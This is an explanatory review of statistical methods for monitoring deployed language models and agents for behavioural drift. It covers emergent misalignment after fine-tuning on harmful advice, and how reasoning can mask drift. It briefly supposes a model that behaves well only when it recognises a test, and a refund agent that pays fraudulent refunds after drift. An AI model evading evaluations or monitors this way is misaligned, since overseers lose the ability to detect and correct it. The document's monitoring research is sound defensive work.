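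The fingerprint contains features of each trace and summaries across all six traces. For each known model, Wang and colleagues fit a probability distribution to repeated fingerprints. They attribute a new fingerprint to the model whose distribution fits it best.

The evaluation covered 24 models from eight families on three harnesses. When the true model was always one of the 24, the method identified it 91.4% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the harness, compared with about 4% for random guessing. These results are strong evidence that models differ in how they work through a task, and that a few well-chosen tasks can reveal the difference.

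The results were weaker when the test included models the method had never seen, which it should label "unknown". Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on known and unknown models, was about 80%. If the error rate were the same for both groups, one audit in five of an unchanged, known model would wrongly return "unknown". A weekly audit would produce about ten such results a year, so a team would need to repeat an audit before acting on its result.

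The same model can behave differently in different harnesses, so Wang and colleagues collected separate reference data for each harness. If a team updates its harness between two samples, the test may detect a difference caused by that update rather than by a change in the model. The team should keep the harness fixed during a comparison, or rerun the old model in the new harness if the old model is still available.

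Web-browsing agents show similar differences. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) used a script on the web page to record an agent's actions and their timing, and identified the underlying model from these with an F1 score of up to 96%. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing and scrolling patterns distinguish browsing agents from people and from one another, while the technical details of their browsers distinguish them poorly.

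Timing is a risky feature for a drift monitor. *Known By Their Actions* reports that adding random delays between actions made its classifier much less accurate, though retraining it on delayed traces restored most of its performance. A busy server could also delay an agent's actions. In Bhardwaj's measurements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 2.9 seconds per run, with a standard deviation of 3.8 seconds. A test that included timing could raise an alarm just because the server was slow, so a team interested in the agent's decisions should monitor timing separately.

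Telling models apart is also easier than detecting drift in one model. Two models from different companies may differ in dozens of behaviours, while an update to one model may change a single behaviour slightly. An accuracy of 95% at telling 24 models apart does not measure the power to detect such an update. To estimate that power, a researcher would have to make a known change to one agent and count how often the test detects it, then count false alarms when the agent has not changed.

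### Using traces to decide which tests to run

Muse and colleagues come closer to that design because they study known changes to the prompt and the model. But their goal is to predict from traces where the pass rate is most likely to have fallen, because rerunning every test after each change is expensive.

They first divide a set of software-repair tasks into groups of similar tasks that the old version mostly solves or mostly fails. Then they train a model to predict failure from features of the old version's traces. One feature is the average movement between stages. Another uses the Shannon entropy $H$ of the stages in a run, which is high when the agent divides its steps evenly among many stages and low when it spends most of them on one. They compare it with the average $\mu_H$ and standard deviation $\sigma_H$ in successful runs:

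$$\frac{H-\mu_H}{\sigma_H}.$$

After a change, Muse and colleagues run a few tasks from each group on the new version and rank the groups by how much their predicted risk of failure has risen. With this ranking, they found groups with real regressions sooner than with a random order, for all the datasets and testing budgets they tried.

Random order is a weak baseline, and one feature compares the agent's edits with a known correct fix, which a team monitoring live requests would not have. The method also produces a ranking whether or not anything has changed, so it can't replace a test with a controlled false-alarm rate. But it is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of evidence. If the refund agent's traces shifted on tickets about late deliveries, that would be a good reason to use the next hundred runs on such tickets, including some with made-up order numbers.

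## How to establish that a monitor can detect drift

Bhardwaj reported 86% power without testing an unchanged agent or introducing a known change, so nobody can tell what the figure measures. Any monitor needs to be tested on an unchanged model, to measure how much apparent drift is noise, and on models altered by known amounts, to find how large a change must be before the monitor reports it.

The fullest example is Kaplan's study of whether training on harmful medical advice changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, a side effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Kaplan tested two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no such reasoning phase. There were three sets of questions:

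- Self-interest (30 questions): does the model decline resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need?
- Oversight (30 questions): does it accept being stopped or modified by its operator?
- Harmful requests (35 questions from an existing benchmark, HarmBench): does it refuse?

Each question in the first two sets had six paraphrases. Kaplan calls the question a stem, and the analysis counts each stem as one observation. Every model answered every prompt twice, and a separate classifier model labelled each reply as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies, in percentage points.

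### Null tests

A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero even if the classifier is biased, because the bias affects both samples equally. On self-interest, Kaplan's paired samples typically differed by about 3 points. There were two false alarms in 40 comparisons on self-interest, one in 40 on oversight, and none in 40 on harmful requests.

Forty comparisons give only a rough estimate of the monitor's false-alarm rate. Two alarms in forty are consistent with a true rate from 0.6% to 17%. Estimating a 5% rate to within two percentage points takes about 450 comparisons.

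A null test also measures only the kinds of variation that differ between its two samples. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different server instances, its self-interest readings varied by up to about 3 points, and one of these differences was statistically significant. Most of that difference came from replies in which the model had misunderstood the question. A company that monitors a deployed model compares outputs from different days and often different servers, so its null samples should come from different days and servers too.

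The sample sizes used to set the alarm threshold also have to match those used in monitoring. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for monitoring agents, turns each reasoning trace into a vector and compares the average of an agent's 100 most recent traces with the average of 500 stored ones. If a team sets the threshold by splitting the 500 stored traces in half and comparing the halves, the variance of that difference is proportional to $1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008$, but in use it is proportional to $1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012$. With a single number per trace, this mismatch would raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 11%. With vectors, an unchanged agent exceeded the threshold about 90% of the time. About a hundred independent dimensions would be enough to produce that rate.

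Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, also used a null test to check the software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that, apart from rounding, leaves the output distribution unchanged. Any larger difference therefore points to a fault in the implementation, and Kaplan found two such faults this way during development. In the final run, a judge that rated replies from 1 to 7 scored the Llama version 0.14 points below the reference model, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. With four null readings, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is 19%. But this version's replies to hard problems were about a third longer than the reference model's, so chance is not a very convincing explanation. Kaplan did not find the cause.

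### Changes of known strength

For the drift study, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions. Each question had a correct answer and a subtly harmful one, so Kaplan could vary the share of harmful answers, or dose, from 0% to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same.

The main comparisons use the 0% model as the baseline instead of the original model, because fine-tuning on correct advice also changes behaviour. It reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of control. Twelve of its thirteen harmful training sets have a control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these models showed almost no rise in misalignment.

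A matched control isolates the effect of the harmful content. A customer who only wants to know whether the model has changed should compare it with the original and count a 31-point fall in refusals as drift, whatever the cause.

Training models on several proportions of bad data can reveal thresholds that a single proportion would miss. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but with insecure code it took 75%. A team that had tested its monitor only on models trained on entirely harmful data would not know how it performed below either threshold.

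The measured effect of a known change can vary with the prompts and settings used to test it. In Kaplan's earlier study, two ways of skipping some of a model's layers lowered scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points on the seven-point scale. In the main run, which used random sampling and added harder problems, they lowered scores by 1.07 and 1.67 points. A team should therefore calibrate a monitor with the prompts and settings it will use.

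### Where the noise comes from

A team deciding what to spend money on needs to know how much of the noise comes from each source. Kaplan measured the classifier's share by scoring the same replies twice, and used the null tests to measure the share due to the model's own randomness. The rest reflects real differences in drift between questions. The classifier accounted for 2–16% of the variance of a single comparison between two replies, and the model's randomness accounted for 73–96%.

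These shares change when the replies are averaged. Randomness partly cancels across the twelve replies to a stem, but a stem that drifts more than others does so in all its paraphrases. Dividing the share for a single comparison by Kaplan's design effect gives the share in the final result:

| Self-interest comparison with the 0% model | Randomness, one pair of replies | Design effect | Randomness, final average |
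|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose | 84% | 0.9 | 93% |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% dose | 81% | 1.3 | 62% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% dose | 82% | 2.4 | 34% |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% dose | 73% | 3.0 | 24% |

Reruns reduce only the last column. In the bottom row, unlimited reruns would shrink the standard error by about 13%, while doubling the number of stems would shrink it by 29%. Kaplan's advice to use more questions is therefore right for large drifts that vary between questions. For the small drifts in the top row, reruns would help almost as much as doubling the stems, which is consistent with Wang's finding that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the total.

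A consistent classifier can still be inaccurate, and its errors cancel fully in a before-and-after comparison only when nothing has changed. If the classifier correctly labels a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $t$ of safe ones, a true change of $\Delta$ in the harmful rate appears as

$$(s + t - 1)\,\Delta.$$

Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught 77% of known harmful answers and passed every known correct one. A true rise of 10 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers would therefore appear as a rise of 7.7 points.

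### The smallest drift a design can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a design detects with a stated power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, it is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE,$$

where $SE$ is the standard error of the measured drift. For 90% power it is 16% larger. With only 30 stems, an exact calculation uses the t distribution and gives about 2.9 standard errors.

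Kaplan's figures range from about 3 to 23 points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% dose against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% dose against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% dose against original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: 0% dose against original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest test is most precise with reasoning on. Qwen then gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time, so its replies vary little. The harmful-request set has no paraphrases and could miss a 20-point drop in refusals.

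Kaplan calculated these values after the experiments. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing that also calculated its values afterwards, notes that such figures describe the sensitivity of a finished design and are not planned power. To plan a test, a team can start from Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of a paired difference between two models is usually close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $N$ the number of questions. With 500 questions and 70% accuracy, the minimum detectable change is about 5.7 points. That figure is probably somewhat high for two versions of the same model, because they usually resemble each other more than two different models do.

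The same arithmetic casts doubt on many published drift rates. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. One widely used evaluation of emergent misalignment has eight questions, so even thousands of replies provide only eight independent observations of how drift varies between questions.

When a comparison detects no change, Kaplan reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, which is the interval an equivalence test would use. With reasoning on, the 75% dose changed self-interest by −1.2 points, with a range of ±2.9. With reasoning off, the 25% dose changed it by −4.7 points, with a range of ±9.2, so that result is consistent with either no drift or fairly large drift.

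### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan's central result comes from asking the same fine-tuned models the same questions with reasoning on and with it off:

| Harmful share of training data | Self-interest drift, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, on | Harmful medical answers, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
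| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At the 75% dose, the model appeared unchanged with reasoning on but very different with it off. The reasoning-off difference was large in all three runs, but its size is less certain than the −30.4 points in the table would imply, because two later runs gave −20.9 and −22.9. Llama, which never reasons before answering, drifted by 18.6 points at the same dose.

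The test with reasoning on had the smaller minimum detectable drift, 3.2 points, but it was much worse at detecting the 75% dose. If that dose truly shifted answers by 1.2 points, the test had only about an 18% chance of detecting it. The test with reasoning off was almost certain to detect the dose, despite the extra noise. A team comparing two designs should therefore check which known changes each can detect, as well as its minimum detectable drift in points.

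A ceiling effect is only part of the explanation. The 0% model gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time with reasoning and 87.8% without, so there was less room for differences to show with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the rate fell from 87.8% to 57.4%, a drop of about 1.7 in log-odds. The same log-odds drop from 96.6% would leave 84%, a fall of 12 points that the test would easily have detected.

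A little reasoning is enough to hide most of the drift. In one of the later runs, the drift at the 75% dose was −20.9 points when the model answered without reasoning and −4.7 when it first reasoned for up to 256 tokens. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, though the evidence for this is weaker. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed the model's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Kaplan also suggests that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again. Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies at the 75% dose, so the model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions.

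Kaplan describes the drift as having been "there all along", which is true of the weights, but behavioural drift is a change in what the deployed model does. If a service always runs with reasoning on, the near-zero result is accurate for its answers to these questions. The reasoning-off result shows what could happen if the operator shortened or disabled reasoning to save money.

Turning reasoning off can make a model look safer or less safe, depending on the model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion one. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but mid-sized ones safer.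 Both studies measured safety in each setting, but neither tested which setting is better at revealing a later change. The more sensitive setting may differ between models, so a team should test both.

### Checking the drift inside the model

Kaplan also looked for the change in the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute while processing text. The method comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, such as honesty or power-seeking, they give a model system prompts that encourage the trait and others that oppose it. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length one, is a direction $d$. If the average activation on a fixed set of neutral prompts moves from $\bar h_0$ to $\bar h_1$ after fine-tuning, the reading is

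$$(\bar h_1 - \bar h_0)\cdot d.$$

On Qwen, the power-seeking reading reached 20% of its full shift at the 25% dose, 49% at 50%, 71% at 75% and 94% at 90%. Self-interest drift with reasoning off also reached 71% of its full size at the 75% dose. The power-seeking readings don't depend on Kaplan's questions or classifier, so they are good evidence that the reasoning-off drift was real. They come from the prompt, with reasoning off and before the model writes anything, so they can't predict what it will say after reasoning.

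An internal reading can also shift when the model has not become harmful. Training on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful answers, but it did not make the model's replies more self-interested. Nghiem and colleagues also found large shifts after harmless fine-tuning. Their monitor, which combined all seven readings, missed 1.8% of dangerous training checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. The 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs, so both rates are less certain than they would be with 468 independent checkpoints.

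A model's activations may show drift earlier than its answers do. In the experiment on GPT-4o, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But that score used only 44 prompts, and a zero score on 44 prompts is consistent with misaligned answers to up to about 6.6% of similar prompts. The feature could therefore have seemed to give earlier warning partly because the behavioural test was weak. Customers of a closed model also have no access to its activations.

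### What the result means for choosing a test

Kaplan's measure is a pass rate. The classifier marks each reply as acceptable or not, and the analysis compares the shares of acceptable replies. With suitable questions and reasoning off, this measure easily detected the 50% dose. A pass-rate test can therefore be a good drift monitor if its evaluator checks the behaviour that changed.

With reasoning on, a more detailed score did not help. Kaplan had another model rate the stored replies from 1 to 7, to catch answers that were still acceptable but more self-serving. At the 75% dose, the average rating changed by −0.02, compared with −1.74 with reasoning off. The scale left little room to show an improvement or a small difference, since 97% of replies from the model at the 0% dose scored 7. Elsewhere, the ratings picked up a small change in Llama that the yes/no labels missed, but they missed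 a fall in refusals that the labels picked up.

No scorer can detect a difference that is absent from the replies, so changing the test conditions was the right step. But the study doesn't show that every test on the replies would have failed, because Kaplan did not apply MMD or any other test of the whole output distribution. The wording may have changed in ways that neither scorer measured.

Simply counting how often a model used up its token allowance before answering did detect that fine-tuning had happened, and it needs no judge. The unmodified Qwen almost never ran out of tokens, but the 0% model did so at least once on 30% of probes and the 100% model on 40%. The count is a good signal that the model has changed, but it does not reliably show whether the change is harmful, because fine-tuning on correct advice caused most of the increase.

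Combining different behaviours into one score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with reasoning turned on, the overall score across seven dimensions of alignment fell by 2.6 points, and the interval for the change ran from −8.2 to 2.4. Self-interest fell by about 18 points and oversight by about 16. If the seven dimensions counted equally and the other five had not moved, the overall score would have fallen by about 4.9 points. The interval is wide enough that the test would detect a fall of that size less than half the time. Across eight models, Domingues and colleagues also found that fine-tuned versions with nearly the same overall misalignment rate differed greatly in which behaviours had changed.

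### How far the calibration carries over

Kaplan caused all the drift deliberately, training mostly on one topic, in two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Most doses had only one training run, including the three from 90% to 99% used to locate the jump with reasoning on. The study didn't test closed models or updates by providers. Its doses are a sound way to compare test conditions on these models, but a team can't convert "75% harmful advice" into the size of an ordinary update to a commercial model.

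The questions are also easy to recognise as tests. Two judge models rated how likely they were to come from a test instead of a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Kaplan found almost no correlation between how test-like a self-interest question looked and how much its answers drifted. That is only mildly reassuring, because the study had no real users' questions for comparison. A model that deliberately behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass every question.

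### Calibrating a monitor for the refund agent

A team that can't retrain its model can still make a known change. For the refund agent, it could write a second system prompt that tells the agent to pay without looking up the order, run both versions on the same kinds of tickets, and mix the traces in known proportions. If the altered agent never looks up an order, replacing 10% of normal runs with altered ones lowers the lookup share from 90% to 81%. With 200 normal runs and 200 mixed ones, two-sided tests at the 5% level would give roughly these results:

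| Altered runs in the mixture | Lookup share | Lookup test reports a change | Pass-rate test reports a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 81% | 73% | 5% |
| 20% | 72% | over 99% | 5% |

The 0% row is the null test. The minimum detectable drift is a mixture in which about 11% of runs are altered. A team that ran this calibration before relying on its pass rate would learn that the pass rate misses skipped lookups, without waiting for a provider to change the model.

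Mixing imitates an update that strongly affects some runs. An update that slightly changes every run could produce the same lookup share but a different spread of costs or lengths. Testing a monitor of those features therefore requires a second kind of known change, such as a milder instruction applied to every run.

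## Monitoring continuously without constant false alarms

A calibrated lookup test has a 5% false-alarm rate each time a team runs it. But a provider can change a model on any day, so the team will want to test every day, and the false alarms add up. If the agent never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in thirty independent daily tests is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

A Bonferroni correction would set each test's significance level at 0.17%. With 20 runs of each version a day, this lowers a single test's power to detect the refund agent's missing lookups from 60% to about 15%. This approach also wastes data, because each test leaves out the runs from earlier days.

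Repeated tests on overlapping data also give false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests for silent changes in judge models. The judge repeatedly re-scores items that people have already scored, and a test looks for a change in the gap between its scores and theirs. Li calls a rolling z-test the industry default, which compares the latest scores with a baseline at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. When the judge had not changed, this test gave a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another, even though each stream had at most 240 scores.

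Setting a very high threshold is a crude way to limit false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly, so tests at the 5% level could have given more than 200 false alarms a day. They reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and above a fixed minimum. This rule has no stated false-alarm rate, and it misses small changes.

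### Wald's sequential test

Sequential tests accumulate evidence from one run to the next. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, multiplies together how much better the new distribution $Q$ explains each observation than the old distribution $P$:

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}.$$

The test reports a change when $\Lambda_n$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and accepts "no change" when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $1-\beta$ is the intended power.

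Suppose a team knows that the refund agent used to look up 90% of orders and wants to detect a fall to 60%. Each skipped lookup multiplies $\Lambda$ by $0.4/0.1 = 4$, and each lookup multiplies it by $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and 80% power, the limits are 16 and 0.21. The test raises an alarm if the first two runs skip the lookup, and ends with "no change" if the first four runs all include it. If the agent has changed, the test takes about eight runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 13 for similar error rates.

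This suits a single check of a new version, and Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* uses it to stop pass-rate checks early. It is less suitable for continuous monitoring because it stops once it accepts "no change", and the provider might update the model the next day.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, published in 1954, never accepts "no change". Whenever the accumulated ratio falls below 1, the procedure resets it to 1:

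$$M_n = \frac{Q(x_n)}{P(x_n)}\,\max(M_{n-1},\,1).$$

Evidence against a later change therefore can't build up during a long quiet period. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) cites proofs that, when the distributions before and after the change are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure that gives false alarms equally rarely.

For the refund agent, raising an alarm when $M_n \ge 1{,}000$ guarantees an average of at least 1,000 runs before a false alarm, though the true average is nearer 10,000. After lookups fall to 60%, the alarm goes off in a little over 20 runs on average.

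Factories usually apply CUSUM to a standardised measurement $z_t$, such as a daily average expressed in standard deviations from its normal level:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

A second sum tracks falls, and either sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. Bourazas (2026) recommends, in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect. A smaller $k$ detects small shifts better but reacts slowly to large ones.

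With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4.77$, the average time to a false alarm is 370 checks, according to the software company SigmaXL. The median is 255, so a team that checks daily is more likely than not to get a false alarm within a year. A lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 10 checks. Separate daily tests with the same average time to a false alarm would take about 44 checks to detect that shift.

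### Power, delay and time between false alarms

Power at a fixed sample size is the wrong measure for a monitor that never stops. Given enough time, CUSUM will detect a lasting fall in lookups to 60% with certainty, and it will also eventually give a false alarm on an unchanged agent. What matters is how long each takes. If the alarm comes at time $\tau$ and the change at time $\nu$, the two measures are

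$$\text{average run length} = \mathbb{E}[\tau \mid \text{no change}], \qquad \text{detection delay} = \mathbb{E}[\tau - \nu \mid \tau > \nu].$$

A higher alarm threshold increases both the average time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. An experiment with a time limit can also report a detection rate, but the rate depends on the limit. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors long dialogues, counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change.

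### Testing by betting

Wald's test and CUSUM require knowing the old and new distributions, which a team rarely does, but testing by betting does not. A gambler starts with one unit and bets that the new version's outputs will differ from the old version's in a particular way. The gambler's wealth measures the evidence of a change.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply this to a behaviour score between 0 and 1, such as the toxicity of a reply. In each round, both versions answer the same prompt. If their scores are $b_t$ and $b'_t$, the wealth becomes

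$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the betting score. The function $\phi$ is the gambler's strategy. Its values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it may depend only on earlier rounds. Richter and colleagues use a small neural network for $\phi$ and retrain it after each batch.

If nothing has changed, the average betting score is 1 whatever the strategy, so no strategy can be expected to make money. Ville's inequality (1939) then guarantees that the probability of the wealth *ever* reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At the 5% level, the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. The test is therefore anytime-valid, which means a team can check the wealth after every round and stop whenever it likes.

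For the refund agent, let the score be 1 for a lookup and 0 for no lookup, and fix $\phi$ at 0.2 and −0.2 for those scores. Six rounds might go like this:

| Round | Old version | New version | Betting score | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up | Looked up | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Looked up | Skipped | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Looked up | Looked up | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 4 | Skipped | Looked up | 0.6 | 0.84 |
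| 5 | Looked up | Skipped | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 6 | Looked up | Skipped | 1.4 | 1.65 |

Nine winning rounds without a loss would raise the wealth from 1 to 20.7. If the lookup rate is 90% for the old version and 60% for the new one, the wealth takes about 35 rounds on average to reach 20. A one-sided test with a fixed 23 runs of each version has 80% power, so being able to stop at any time requires some extra runs.

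A late change takes longer to detect because the gambler loses money before it happens. With this fixed strategy, 500 rounds on an unchanged agent would typically reduce the wealth to about 0.0004, and the test would then need about 120 rounds to detect the missing lookups. With a strategy that learns, the gambler would bet less before the change and lose less.

A monitor can avoid this problem by starting a new one-unit bet in every round and adding up the wealth of all the bets. If $S_t$ is the betting score, the total is

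$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,S_t.$$

If nothing changes, the average total after $t$ rounds is $t$, so setting the alarm at a total of 1,000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 rounds before a false alarm. For the refund agent, the average delay in detecting drift is at most about 80 rounds, however long the agent ran before it drifted. In exchange, the team gives up the 5% limit on the chance of *ever* having a false alarm.

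The $1/\alpha$ threshold also works within a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that scores a model's partial answer after each step and raises an alarm when the scores look much more like those of failed answers than those of successful ones.

### Detecting changes in toxicity

Richter and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tried their test on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on harmful answers, and saved ten altered checkpoints. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the replies.

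With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least-changed checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts as the change grew. On unchanged models, the observed false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. With 24 repetitions per model, that means at most one false alarm each, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 21%. Stronger evidence of a low false-alarm rate comes from Ville's inequality and from an additional experiment that compared ten altered Llama checkpoints with themselves and produced two false alarms in 240 tests.

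Richter and colleagues also applied an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 repetitions for two models and none for the third. This is a much smaller excess of false alarms than Li found. One likely reason is that both samples came from the same prompts, so their scores were more alike than scores from the independent samples that the test assumes.

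The betting test can detect only changes in the score it uses, so a toxicity score would not reveal the refund agent's missing lookups. Opposite changes on different prompts can also cancel out, because the betting strategy depends only on the score. Richter and colleagues add that the test is unsuitable for detecting backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger.

### Allowing a tolerance

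To ignore small changes, Richter and colleagues divide each betting score by $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The null hypothesis becomes that the distance between the two versions is at most $\varepsilon$, where distance is the largest average difference in $\phi$ across all allowed strategies. Wealth now shrinks unless the difference is large enough to offset the division.

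They chose the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by measuring the effect of a change they considered acceptable. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings gave a distance of 0.0038 on toxicity. With that tolerance and 4,000 prompts, every repetition of the test detected all five copies that had been fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The test detected each copy less often as they raised the tolerance towards that copy's distance from the original model.

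For one copy, 3 of 24 repetitions gave an alarm at two settings where the tolerance exceeded the copy's estimated distance. At a true alarm rate of 5%, the probability of three or more alarms is 11.6%, so the result is only weak evidence of a problem. Richter and colleagues report a probability of up to 8.6%, but that is the probability of exactly three alarms.

The test can also miss changes that exceed the tolerance. Suppose strategies can only use values of $\phi$ between −0.2 and 0.2. The refund agent's distance is then $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, which is above a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The logarithm of the wealth would grow by about 0.09 per round without the tolerance, but with it falls by about 0.01 per round, so the test will probably never report the change. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the paper's proof that the test eventually detects every change above $\varepsilon$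 assumes a growth rate that no allowed strategy achieves here.

The acceptable change can also be a poor basis for the tolerance. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the effect of adding example translations to the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the examples raised the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, only from 0.168 to 0.177. The test then distinguished Llama from Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, in nearly all repetitions after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the examples raised the score from 0.079 to 0.121, which gave a much larger tolerance. The test then found no difference between that model without examples and a larger Aya model that scored 0.123, even though the Aya model's score was 55% higher.

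### Most detectable changes may be harmless

A sensitive monitor will report many harmless changes, such as the new hardware supplier and the missing space at the start of each reply described earlier. If these alarms keep waking engineers, the engineers will start to ignore them.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore test for harm directly. A team chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a correct one. The risk $R$ is the average loss, and the null hypothesis is that it has risen by no more than a tolerance:

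$$R_{\text{now}} \le R_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

The monitor calculates an upper confidence bound on the old risk and a lower bound on the current risk that stays valid however often the team checks it. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The monitor detects larger increases in risk sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) notes the same for a related method.

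In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether a classifier's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. It consistently rose that much only when they moved the digits to a different position in the image, although this distortion looked the least harmful to the human eye. This supports measuring harm directly, since how large a change looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does.

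The two kinds of test fail in different ways:

| | Test for any change | Test for a rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Outputs or scores from both versions | Outputs with reliable verdicts |
| Refund agent skips lookups on genuine orders | Alarm, if the score includes lookups | No alarm |
| Update makes replies more formal | Alarm, if the score includes style | No alarm |
| What it misses | Changes outside the chosen score | Harm outside the chosen loss or within the tolerance |

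With this tolerance, serious harm can go undetected if it is rare. In the earlier example of made-up order numbers, the agent's change quadruples its false payments from 0.1% to 0.4% of tickets, which is still within a tolerance of one percentage point. A team worried about fraud could use a loss that counts only false payments and set a much smaller tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also offer a version that allows the risk to vary over time, by testing the average risk since monitoring began. It can be very slow to detect a change. If the wrong-refund rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 15%, the running average does not rise by five points until day 200, even with perfect measurement. To detect a change at an unknown time, they suggest starting a new test at every step, which avoids diluting new failures with old successes.

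Reliable verdicts are often the main expense in monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a judge model marks 6% of 10,000 refunds as wrong. On 200 other refunds that people have also checked, the judge marks 6.5% as wrong and the people mark 5%. The corrected estimate is $6 + (5 - 6.5) = 4.5\%$. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge does little to reduce the number of human labels needed.

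### Fixed probes and live traffic

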